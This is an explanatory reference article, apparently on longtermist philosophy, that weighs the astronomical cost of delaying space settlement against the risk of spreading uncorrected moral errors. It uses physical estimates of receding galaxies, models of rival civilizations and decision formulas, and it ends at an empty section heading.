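# Expanding into space now or waiting for better values: the cost of delay against the cost of moral error

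## The choice between expanding now and waiting

Space settlement on the largest scale would mean sending self-sufficient craft to other galaxies and using the matter and energy there to support life. A civilization able to do this could launch as soon as its craft are ready, or wait centuries or millennia while its members examine what they want the new settlements to contain. Philosophers who study the long-term future have debated this choice since the early 2000s because both options seem to involve a very large loss. Waiting puts resources permanently out of reach, while launching early spreads any moral mistakes the civilization has not yet noticed, which may then be impossible to correct.

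### The waiting fleet

Imagine a civilization around a single star that has ended war and disease and sees no threat to its survival. It has built a fleet of probes, each able to travel to another galaxy, copy itself there and build a society from a plan it carries. The plan is the best its designers know how to write. It includes the burrowers, a species the civilization bred for mining and keeps underground in great numbers for their whole lives. Almost everyone assumes that nothing that happens to a burrower matters. A few people are uneasy and ask that the fleet wait ten thousand years while people properly consider this question and others that nobody has yet thought to raise.

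If the fleet leaves now and the majority are right about the burrowers and everything else in the plan, the civilization gains ten thousand years and loses nothing. If they are wrong, the probes will repeat the error in every galaxy they reach, and there may be nobody at the other end willing to adopt a correction sent later. The launch is also an unusually consequential decision. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that anyone will ever have.

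If the fleet waits, the expansion of the universe will carry some galaxies that the probes could reach today permanently out of range. Stars will also keep burning fuel that no one is using, and even if the delay brings ten thousand years of careful thought, that fuel and any lives it could have supported can't be recovered.

The burrowers illustrate a more realistic concern. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of waiting, suggests that people who had set out into space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Few of those earlier people would have thought their plan needed ten thousand years of review.

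The case makes waiting easier than it would be in reality, because the civilization is safe while it waits and decides as one body. A real civilization might destroy itself in year three thousand, or a faction might launch ships of its own. The case also leaves out the middle course of reflecting while expanding. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* replied that moral reflection is good alongside expansion but not if it delays expansion for long. This middle course is worthwhile only if a corrected plan can catch up with probes already on their way, or if the settlers remain willing to change their minds.

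### Putting both losses on one scale

Both losses are so large as counts of stars or lives that comparing them that way is not very informative, so it is better to use fractions. *Attainable value* is the value of the best future that a civilization could feasibly reach. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define "feasibly" more precisely by using the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which allows for exceptional luck and care but not miracles. The *value share*, q, is the expected fraction of attainable value that a civilization's values would realise, averaged over the ways its expansion might turn out.

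A fraction of value needs a definition, since goodness has no natural unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill supply one by way of gambles. On their test, the best future is more than twice as good as some other future F if an even chance of the best future or near-term extinction would be better than F for certain. The same idea gives a full scale. Set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Then look for the probability p at which

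F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best future and chance 1 − p of extinction.

The value of F is p. Values can be negative. A future with a value of −1 is so bad that a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance of the best future would be no better than extinction. The scale describes which outcome to hope for, but doesn't settle whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives to get it. It also assumes a moral view that ranks all outcomes consistently, which some reasonable views don't do because they treat certain futures as incomparable.

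As MacAskill points out, a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible, so a low value share need not mean a grim future.

How much the size of a future matters depends on how one adds up lives. The *total view* holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, whoever the people are. A million happy lives in another galaxy count as much as a million here, and losing access to a galaxy reduces the total by the wellbeing its inhabitants would have had. Both delay and error matter greatly on this view, which makes it the usual starting point. Among the alternatives, the assessment changes most under a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose.

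*Value error* is the shortfall in q that comes from expanding under mistaken values. For the waiting fleet, it is the difference between the share the civilization would realise under its present plan and the share it would realise under a corrected plan, with the same craft and institutions. Even a corrected plan might leave q well below 1, because people can know what is good and not care about it, or care but have a political system that gives them no way to act. Moral inquiry corrects mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make indifferent people care.

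People can also make a value error without being cruel. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with a critical-level view, which first subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing. If the threshold is 2 and a civilization fills its galaxies with N people at wellbeing 1, whose lives are each mildly worth living, the outcome scores N on the total view and −N on the critical-level view. Conscientious people acting on the total view could therefore produce something worse than empty space if the critical-level view is right.

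Aird's *What is existential security?* (2020) follows Toby Ord, who counts something as an *existential risk* if it could destroy what humanity might achieve over the long run. Besides extinction, the definition covers a collapse or a dystopia from which people could never recover. A drastic and permanent value error would therefore be an existential catastrophe. A smaller error would not, but it could still be a greater loss than a small risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0 but reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. If a surviving civilization without that government has value V, the expected value is 0.99V without the government and 0.95V with it, so the government would lower the expected value even though it removes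 that risk.

### What makes a value mistaken

Calling values mistaken seems to assume that there is some fact they fail to match. A *moral realist* accepts this assumption. MacAskill defines realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which hold whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, the fleet's designers have a false belief, because they think that what happens to the burrowers is not bad when it is.

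An *antirealist* denies that there are moral facts, but can still call values mistaken if the people who hold them would reject them after ideal reflection. Ideal reflection means having full information, clear reasoning and as much time as they needed. The designers are mistaken if they would come to care about the burrowers under those conditions. MacAskill proposes that where the realist speaks of the correct moral view, the antirealist can substitute the preferences one would have after an ideal reflective process. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that someone who thinks beauty is subjective still has every reason to think carefully before trying to make a universe as beautiful as possible. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series on moral antirealism, rejects the inference from "there are no moral facts" to "nothing matters".

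So the comparison works on both readings. Each gives a ranking of futures (the true one, or the one that ideal reflection would yield), the gambles turn that ranking into numbers, and q is calculated from those numbers. The speed at which the galaxies recede is the same on both readings. The comparison also covers purely factual mistakes. If the designers' only error is to think that burrowers feel nothing, people who hold either reading can agree that better biology would expose it.

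A realist, however, has a single ranking to measure by, while an antirealist may face many, because two people could each reflect ideally and still disagree. The same expansion would then have a different q under each person's ranking. Whether one is a realist or an antirealist also affects what to expect from a long debate. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts a 2018 podcast in which MacAskill says that if some moral view is correct, he would hope that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

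On both the realist and the antirealist reading, a civilization could still hold the wrong values when the wait is over. Ten thousand years of actual debate might end in dogma or exhaustion. A realist could then call the result false, and an antirealist could say that ideal reflection would have led to different values. The choice between expanding now and waiting therefore has to account for the possibility that waiting makes values worse, which could never happen if whatever the civilization believed at the end were correct by definition.

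Waiting has no benefit for someone who takes their present values as final and gives no authority to what they would think on reflection. That person would regard any change of mind during the wait as a loss on top of the delay itself, and so would launch today.

### How the question arose

Nick Bostrom opened the discussion in 2003 with a paper on the opportunity cost of delayed technological development, which conservatively estimated that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He did not conclude that everyone should hurry; MacAskill and Assadi quote his advice to utilitarians that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom mainly compared expanding late with never expanding, and the danger of expanding with the wrong values became prominent later. In January 2018, Wiblin and Harris published *Will MacAskill fears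 our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview in which MacAskill described what he called the *long reflection*. A civilization would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then spend perhaps ten thousand years or more working out what is of value before expanding to the stars. He compared this to a person taking time to think before choosing a career. Proposed lengths vary enormously. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gathers figures ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the "thousands or millions of years" that Wei Dai wrote of in 2019. MacAskill himself suggested perhaps a million years in September 2018. More recently, MacAskill and Assadi have listed an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space among the ways to postpone irreversible decisions.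 *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that the wait could be much shorter, because advanced AI might drive more progress in a few years than people could make in a thousand.

The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted over the same period. Bostrom introduced the term for the value lost through delay. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use it in arguments about the long-term future now typically mean the value lost through a failed or flawed expansion. Carl Shulman applied it in 2012 to what humanity would lose if an asteroid killed everyone, and Siebe Rozendal applied it in 2019 to extinction generally. The two senses can favor opposite choices, because waiting adds to waste in Bostrom's sense, while expanding hastily may cause waste in the later sense. The EA Forum entry suggests using "astronomical stakes" for the later meaning and keeping "waste" for the original.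 The terms "delay cost" and "value error" avoid the ambiguity.

### What the answer depends on

Whether the fleet should leave turns on the following quantities, some of them physical and some of them moral.

- The *delay cost*, λ, is the fraction of attainable future value lost for each year that expansion is postponed. The length of the wait matters along with it.
- The value share q has one value under the civilization's present values and another under the values it would hold after waiting. The *break-even gain* is the proportional rise in q that would just repay a wait of a given length. Nothing guarantees that q rises at all.
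- An error made at launch may or may not be open to correction later. If settlers can easily revise the plan, an early start risks little. The danger is *lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions persist for so long that later correction is practically impossible.
- Each year of waiting carries some existential risk, which the imagined case sets to zero. Expansion might lower that risk or raise it.
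- The sign of q matters as well as its size. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, treat it as an open question whether the expected value of humanity's continued existence is positive, negative or unclear. If q were negative and going to stay so, each year in dock would be a gain.
- *Pure time preference*, δ, is a yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues build their research programme on a rate of zero, while acknowledging a substantial literature on both sides.
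- People who will exist only if the expansion goes ahead may count fully, partly or not at all.

A civilization with badly mistaken values could still do better to launch now if it had no prospect of improving them by staying at home. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much to trust whoever would decide later. Greaves and colleagues ask how likely future decision-makers are to use the resources of the cosmos in a way that would make people alive today willing to defer to them now.

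## What a year of delay costs: physical estimates

We can learn more from astronomy about the delay cost λ than about any other quantity that decides whether the fleet should leave. The earliest estimates of λ were counts of lives, which are enormous and depend heavily on what one assumes a life could be made of.

### Counting lost lives

Bostrom's 2003 figures concern the Virgo Supercluster, the concentration of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilization could build computers powered by each star, and adopts an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second per star. The whole supercluster could then support 10⁵⁵ operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, and Bostrom thinks simulating a person's surroundings would add little. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for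 a century, a century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Someone who doubts that a simulation could be a person can't use that figure, so Bostrom gives another for biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would lose about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, hence his "more than ten trillion". He also mentions an older estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. He sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could use all of the lost entropy, which no known technology could do.

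For the same region and century, the loss is 10²³, 10³⁸ or 10⁴⁶ lives, depending on the assumptions. Bostrom only needed the number to be huge, and it is in all three cases. The fraction lost is much easier to agree on, because assuming simulated minds increases both the lives lost to delay and the lives a late expansion would still create by the same factor, 10¹⁵.

### Burning fuel and receding galaxies

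Bostrom's counts concern starlight that nobody collects. Ord (2021) argues in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this loss hardly matters to a sufficiently capable civilization, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives up 5.7% of its mass as light before it falls in. The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year. If a civilization could eventually release 5.7% of the Sun's mass as energy, wasting a year of sunlight would reduce the energy it could get from the Sun by roughly one part in 850 billion.

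A civilization that can only collect starlight loses more from delay. The Sun has around five billion years of steady burning left, so each year of delay wastes about one five-billionth of its remaining output. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so a year of delay wastes a far smaller share of their output.

There may be little hurry to use the energy. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. On Ord's figures, the same energy could do about a trillion times as much computing 500 billion years from now. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware might not work in such cold. Some physicists have also questioned the strategy of waiting.

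The recession of galaxies is harder to get around. The space between clusters of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today towards a distant enough galaxy will never arrive. Ord calls the region that light leaving now could still reach the *affectable universe*. Its edge is 16.5 billion light years away, in distances as they stand today, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. In a year's time the edge will be one light year closer. The volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so taking one light year off a radius r removes a fraction 3/r of the volume:

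λ ≈ 3 / (16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / (5.5 billion).

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, puts the loss at slightly more than one galaxy a year. His figure differs from Ord's because they use different counts of galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) counts only bright galaxies, and at that density the affectable universe holds around six billion. Ord uses a later, higher estimate. With either count, the yearly loss is about one part in five billion of the total.

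Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, reached a similar number in 2013 using almost no cosmology, in an argument that the EA Forum entry on astronomical waste adopts. The universe is a little over ten billion years old. If its usable resources had been decaying by one part in a million each year, practically nothing would remain, so we should expect a rate of no more than about one part in ten billion. The estimate is loose because a decay could have begun recently. The expansion of space, for example, started to accelerate only about six billion years ago. Still, Ord's direct calculation is within a factor of two of this estimate. In a later online discussion, Christiano guessed at a loss of about a billionth a year, five times Ord's figure.

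If the fleet waits ten thousand years, at Ord's rate it loses one part in 500,000 of the galaxies it could have reached, or about 30,000 out of 20 billion. If it waits the million years that MacAskill once suggested for the long reflection, it would lose 0.02%. It would lose 1% after about 50 million years and 20% after about a billion. After roughly 150 billion years, it could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

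A year's delay makes every arrival later, so it takes a light year off the reachable distance whatever deadline one sets. The loss therefore matters even if galaxies at the very edge are not worth having because light leaving today would approach them only after an unlimited time, when their stars had long since gone out. Ord finds that a civilization moving at a constant fraction of light speed reaches half of its reachable galaxies within 30 billion years. If only those count, the relevant radius at light speed is about 13 billion light years and the yearly loss is one part in 4.4 billion, hardly different from the loss when all reachable galaxies count.

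All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown component that accelerates the universe's expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord sorts the alternatives by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant density corresponds to w = −1, and the estimates he cites place w within about 10% of that. Values between −1 and −1/3 give roughly similar results. If w is below −1, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies and atoms, and a civilization may have much less time to spare. If w is above −1/3, the number of galaxies within reach has no finite limit, and delay puts none permanently out of range.

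### Speed matters more than the launch date

Armstrong and Sandberg examined what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. Launching a probe is easier than stopping it, because a fixed launcher powered by sunlight can accelerate it, but the probe must carry the fuel to slow down. The amount of fuel needed rises steeply with speed. For a payload of 30 grams, they judge that nuclear fission rockets could stop a probe from half the speed of light, though they admit this relies on optimistic assumptions about fuel efficiency. Fusion rockets could stop it from 80% of the speed of light, and rockets using matter-antimatter annihilation from 99%. Faster probes can reach far more galaxies.

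| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Furthest distance reached | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

Roughly doubling the speed of probes multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by 36. Twice the distance means eight times the volume, and the rest of the gain comes from the expansion of space, which slows coasting probes and deprives the slower ones of most of their range. Slow probes can recover much of that range by stopping along the way and accelerating again. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that stopping every billion years would carry a probe launched at half light speed 86% further, giving it more than six times the volume.

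Next to this, the launch date hardly registers. Armstrong has suggested that it would be worth waiting a million years for an extra 0.1% of speed. That seems right, since 0.1% more speed adds at least 0.3% to the volume, while the wait costs 0.02%. Sandberg gives a general condition. Over a distance L, a ship that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂ overtakes one that left at speed v₁ if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

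A speed gain of about one part in a billion is enough to make up for a year's delay on a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed. The gain must be hundreds of times larger if the destination is a neighbouring galaxy a few million light years away.

Waiting for faster craft brings limited gains, because nothing can travel faster than light. Going from 99% of light speed to 100% would increase the reachable volume by only about half. The fleet in the imagined case is meant to have craft that are already about as good as possible, so it would gain little from further engineering, and only an improvement in its values could justify waiting.

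Uncertainty about the probe's weight could shift the schedule by more than the ten thousand years that the uneasy minority want to wait. With 30-gram payloads, even the design that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the Sun's output, collected by a swarm of mirrors and engines around the Sun. With 500-tonne payloads, the assumed upper limit, the same design needs 11,400 years of that output.

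### Rivals

The estimates so far are for a universe with no other civilizations. If others are expanding too, a fleet that waits loses galaxies to them long before the expansion of space would have put those galaxies out of reach.

Ord thinks it more likely that humanity is alone in the affectable universe, but in an online reply to a reader he gave a rough estimate of the loss from delay if it is not. Suppose that civilizations arise D light years apart on average, expand at a fraction f of light speed, and permanently keep whatever they reach first. A civilization then loses about 3f/D of the resources it could have had for each year it delays. Two neighbours that start together meet halfway, D/2 light years from each home. If one starts a year late, the other has already covered f light years, so the meeting point moves f/2 light years closer to the latecomer's home. This shrinks the latecomer's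 radius by a fraction f/D, and its volume by about three times that fraction.

If D is a billion light years and f is close to 1, a year of delay loses about one part in 300 million, roughly 17 times the loss for a civilization that is alone. The loss reaches one part in a million only if D is about three million light years, a little more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Matter is far too unevenly distributed on that scale for the formula to be of much use.

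Ord called his calculation off-the-cuff, and the geometry is a little more complicated than a shrinking sphere. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) shows that the boundary between two expanding civilizations is a hyperboloid. It bends around whichever civilization started later, so 3f/D probably understates the latecomer's loss somewhat.

The estimate rests on a model by the physicist S. Jay Olson, set out in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Civilizations appear at random places and times, and each sends out a front of spacecraft in all directions. The chance that a given place is still free at time t is

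g(t) = exp(−∫ r(t′) V(t′, t) dt′),

where r(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one starting at t′ has covered by time t. The integral is the average number of fronts that would have passed over the place, and g is the probability that none has. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses a simplified version in which the fronts reach individual galaxies instead of filling a continuous volume.

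Estimating D requires knowing how often such civilizations appear. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate this for "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they hold and last until another such civilization displaces them. They start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early, given that many stars will shine for trillions of years. This would make sense if grabby civilizations are filling the universe, because any civilization that sees no others around it would have to appear early, before the space is taken.

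The model has three parameters. The first is how the chance of a civilization appearing rises with time. If life has to pass through n very improbable steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ, and the model uses 6 as a middle value for n. The second is the overall rate of appearance, estimated by assuming that the present is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. The third is the speed of expansion. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we would see large altered patches in the sky. We see none, so the estimate is a large fraction of light speed.

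On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. Hanson and colleagues count about 7 × 10⁷ galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side, so each final territory would have the volume of a cube roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years on a side. That side length is a reasonable approximation of D. With f close to 1, Ord's formula gives a yearly loss between one part in 830 million and one part in 130 million.

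By the same geometry, the fraction lost after a longer delay of d years is 1 − (1 − d/D)³, again assuming expansion at close to light speed. The table lists this alongside Ord's figures for a lone civilization.

| Length of wait | Loss if alone | Loss if rivals are 2.5 billion light years apart | Loss if rivals are 0.4 billion light years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.008% |
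| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 12% | 58% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 78% | everything |

In the bottom right-hand case, the rivals arrive before the fleet has left. But even in the crowded universe, the loss stays below 1% for any wait that anyone has proposed for moral reflection.

It would be unwise to rely on these values of D to better than a factor of several. They depend on a single data point, the date humanity appeared, and on the absence of anything odd in the sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the use of the second. If machines can spread without visibly altering the galaxies they reach, an ordinary-looking sky is weaker evidence that no frontier is on its way. Ord describes how a civilization could stay hidden by delaying visible activity in a galaxy until the galaxy's light can no longer escape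 the region the civilization will settle. Unseen neighbours might be closer than the model suggests, in which case a year of delay would lose more. They might also be slower, since the argument for high speed depends on being able to see them, in which case it would lose less.

The nearest possible rival is a faction at home. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place to claim as much of the universe as they can. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources can win every target by sending the same probes to the same places a little faster. The weaker group does best to launch early and in secret, because it will lose any later open race. The civilization in the imagined case avoids this rivalry because it decides as one body. In a divided civilization, a short delay could make a faction lose nearly everything it hoped for, while hardly changing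 the total amount of space eventually settled.

### Lost to whom?

On the total view it doesn't matter who settles a galaxy, so what delay loses to rivals is only the difference between what the fleet would have made of the space and what they will make of it. If q is the fleet's value share and q′ is the share that the rivals' values would realise from the same resources, the yearly loss is about

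(3f/D) × (1 − q′/q), for positive q.

If the rivals would do half as well, the loss is half of Ord's figure. If they would do equally well, the loss is zero, and if they would do better, a slightly longer delay is a net gain. The loss is larger than Ord's figure only if q′ is negative.

A galaxy that recedes out of humanity's affectable universe may still be within reach of a civilization nearer to it, so it is lost to everyone only if no such civilization exists. But starlight that nobody collects is lost whether or not other civilizations exist.

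Nobody has evidence about the values of aliens, so estimates of q′ have to come from general views about values. Someone who expects all civilizations to converge on the same moral truths if they think for long enough may put q′ close to q, or above it if the aliens have been thinking for longer. Someone who thinks values mostly reflect the accidents of a species' history will probably put q′ much lower. Either way, a civilization unsure enough of its own values to consider waiting can't be very confident that it would use a distant galaxy better than aliens would. It might reasonably expect to do better after correcting its values, but that depends on the wait going well.

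Meeting other intelligent life might also change what a civilization wants. Ord suggests that a civilization that had planned to bring life to a barren universe might instead turn to conversation and the exchange of ideas.

### From resources to value

Physical calculations give the fraction of resources lost. This equals λ only if value is proportional to resources, as it is on the total view when every galaxy can support the same amount of wellbeing. If value instead grows as the square root of resources, losing one part in 5 billion of the galaxies loses one part in 10 billion of the value. If value levels off once a civilization has a few million galaxies, waiting a million years loses almost none of it. Bostrom allows for partial cases, such as a view on which diversity is one of several goods and extra people add less and less of it. He argues that his conclusion holds as long as some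 significant part of what matters keeps growing with the number of lives.

Someone who gives less weight to later wellbeing will object to the postponement itself, as well as to any loss of galaxies. However, Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay, despite his own large estimates of the lives lost by waiting.

These physical estimates don't depend on what the probes would build. If the fleet waits ten thousand years, it will still reach all but about one in 500,000 of the galaxies it could have reached by leaving today, whether the settlers free the burrowers or breed them in every galaxy.

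## A rule for comparing delay with moral error

Bostrom judges that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization had only one billion years to use them, a delay of ten million years would take away 1% of what it could achieve, and an extra percentage point of survival probability would add about 1%. The real period is probably longer than a billion years, so a percentage point should justify a delay of more than ten million years.

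This amounts to a delay cost λ of about one part in a billion a year, which is also what Christiano guessed. At the lower rate that Ord calculated from the recession of galaxies, the same percentage point would make up for 50 million years of delay. The starting probability also matters, because going from a 50% to a 51% chance of survival raises expected value by 2% and so would make up for twice as much delay.

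### From survival to quality

Bostrom assumed that the lives lost through delay would have been worth living, but the same arithmetic applies to the quality of the future as well as to the chance of surviving. If better values make the surviving future 1% better, they add as much expected value as a 1% proportional rise in the chance of surviving, and would make up for the same ten million years of delay.

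In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. F plays much the same role as the value share q. If S is 80% and F is 10%, one more percentage point of S raises the product by 1.25%, while one more point of F raises it by 10%. With λ at one part in a billion, the point of S would make up for a delay of about 12 million years, and the point of F for about 95 million. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that a point of F may be much harder to gain, and they think this is where their case for working on F is most likely to fail.

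Multiplying S by F also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. In another of their examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is probably the badly run one, and the future they have saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. A one-point gain in S would then make up for only about two million years of delay.

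Waiting can change both the chance of survival and the value of what survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates the two effects. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. The gain from an action x, compared with a baseline b, is

(Pₓ − P_b) K_b + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b).

Suppose waiting ten thousand years brings a 5% chance of a catastrophe that an immediate launch would have escaped, raises q from 0.10 to 0.12, and loses one in every 100,000 galaxies. The first term is −0.05 × 0.10, or −0.005. The second is almost exactly 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. Waiting is better by 0.014, and the lost galaxies affect only the sixth decimal place.

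### Delay as a shift, better values as a stretch

Comparing waits of different lengths also requires knowing when value arises. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve whose height v(t) is the value humanity achieves per year at time t. The curve runs from the present, at height v₀, to the end of humanity's future at time τ, at height v_τ. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by τ. For a classical utilitarian, the height at time t would be all the happiness existing at that time minus all the suffering.

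A delay of d years (Ord writes δt) slides the whole curve to the right. A flat stretch at the present height fills the gap at the start. If the end date stays where it is, the last d years drop off the other end, so the delay costs about

(v_τ − v₀) × d.

The approximation is good as long as the height changes little over d years at either end. The length of the future doesn't appear in it. A wait of ten thousand years replaces ten thousand years at the final height with ten thousand at the present height, whether humanity has a million years ahead of it or a billion.

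Better values act on the curve differently. If they make every later moment better by the same proportion, they stretch it vertically by some factor γ. Ord calls this an *enhancement*, and it is worth (γ − 1) times the whole area. The benefit therefore grows with the length of the future while the cost of a given delay does not. Setting one against the other, waiting pays when

γ − 1 > (d/τ) × (v_τ − v₀)/v̄.

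If humanity's future is mostly a long plateau far above the present level, the last factor is close to 1, and waiting is worthwhile roughly when the proportional gain in value exceeds the share of the future's duration lost. A ten-thousand-year wait is 1% of a million-year future, so it would need to make that future about 1% better. It would need to make a billion-year future only about 0.001% better.

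Delay loses more value if the curve has a different shape. Ord suggests that the curve for a civilization spreading through space might rise as the cube of time, if each new place yields a continuing stream of value. The factor (v_τ − v₀)/v̄ is then about 4. If each place instead holds a fixed stock of resources, growth is closer to quadratic and the factor is about 3, the same 3 that appears in the formula for the shrinking sphere of reachable galaxies. Neither factor changes the comparison much, but exponential growth would. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, a one-year delay would lose about 2% of the total value, however long the future was. Ord doubts that intrinsic value could grow exponentially for very long, and a civilization limited by the speed of light can't gain resources exponentially.

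Ord also points out that Bostrom was concerned with a temporary shift. Settling space earlier brings forward the build-up of civilization but doesn't make the stars burn out any sooner. So a delay loses years at the peak of the curve, when civilization is at its full size, rather than in the long decline afterwards. To calculate the cost, one replaces v_τ in the formula with the curve's peak height.

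Better values count as an enhancement only if they would not have come about anyway. Suppose the fleet leaves today and its settlers free the burrowers after a thousand years. Waiting ten thousand years to free them first would gain at most a thousand years of better treatment early on, when there are few settlements, and would lose ten thousand years of settlement at full size. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposed enhancements, and that changes to values made before a lock-in are among those best able to overcome it.

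### When the end moves too

The cost of delay so far assumes a fixed end date. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) considers what happens if the date can move. The Sun will burn out, or an asteroid on a collision course will arrive, on the same date whatever humanity has been doing. But a civilization might also end because it has accumulated too much bureaucracy, exhausted its resources or invented a weapon it can't survive. If the end depends on how far the civilization has developed, a delay of d years also postpones the end by d years.

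In that case, the civilization has all the years it would have had, plus d more at its present level, so a delay loses no value and adds about v₀ × d. Ord compares speeding up progress under these conditions to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. In this comparison, delay would mean hearing the early track twice. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he allows for endings that depend partly on the date and partly on how far the civilization has developed.

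For the waiting fleet, this caveat removes only part of the loss from delay. A civilization that stores matter and burns it at its own pace can postpone its whole history without losing that fuel. But the universe keeps expanding in the meantime, so the civilization still loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies each year, even if its own end is delayed by exactly as long as it waits.

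Waiting may also add years of exposure to danger. This follows from the reasoning behind Ord's point that speeding up progress could be good even if the end date is not fixed, provided it avoids the risk of the years it skips.

### When to stop waiting

Ord's comparison shows whether a wait of a given length beats leaving at once, but not which length is best. Engineers have studied a similar problem for ordinary interstellar probes, which a faster probe launched later may overtake. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) recounts Kennedy's 2006 result that if attainable speed grows exponentially, there is a best launch date, which minimizes the total of waiting and travel time. The waiting fleet also has a best date if its values improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

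The following rule is this reference's own working. Let q(T) be the civilization's value share after waiting T years, and let h be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that launching would have avoided. With δ for pure time preference, the value of launching after T years is proportional to

q(T) × exp(−(λ + h + δ)T).

One more year of waiting raises q by the proportion q′/q, where q′ now means the yearly increase in q and not the value share of rivals. It also shrinks everything else by the proportion λ + h + δ. So the civilization should keep waiting while

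q′/q > λ + h + δ

and launch when the two sides are equal.

Foresters use a similar rule to decide when to fell trees. Roughly, a stand is worth leaving while its value grows faster than the interest rate, and a risk of fire acts like extra interest. Reed and Apaloo (1991), in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, a study of when to thin young forests, find that if thinning doesn't affect the fire hazard, the forester can add the hazard to the discount rate and then solve the problem as though there were no risk. The h in the stopping rule works the same way under a similar condition, which is that the yearly risk is steady and doesn't depend on how the civilization spends its wait.

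The rule covers only the next year of delay, so it can mislead. Suppose moral inquiry makes no progress for five thousand years and then someone discovers that burrowers suffer, which raises q by 10%. In the first year q′ is zero, so the rule favors launching, even though waiting the full five thousand years would be well justified. When progress comes in jumps, a better test compares the whole rise in q with the break-even gain. With h and δ at zero, the break-even gain is exp(λd) − 1, which is very nearly λd for any wait much shorter than a billion years.

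### An example with numbers

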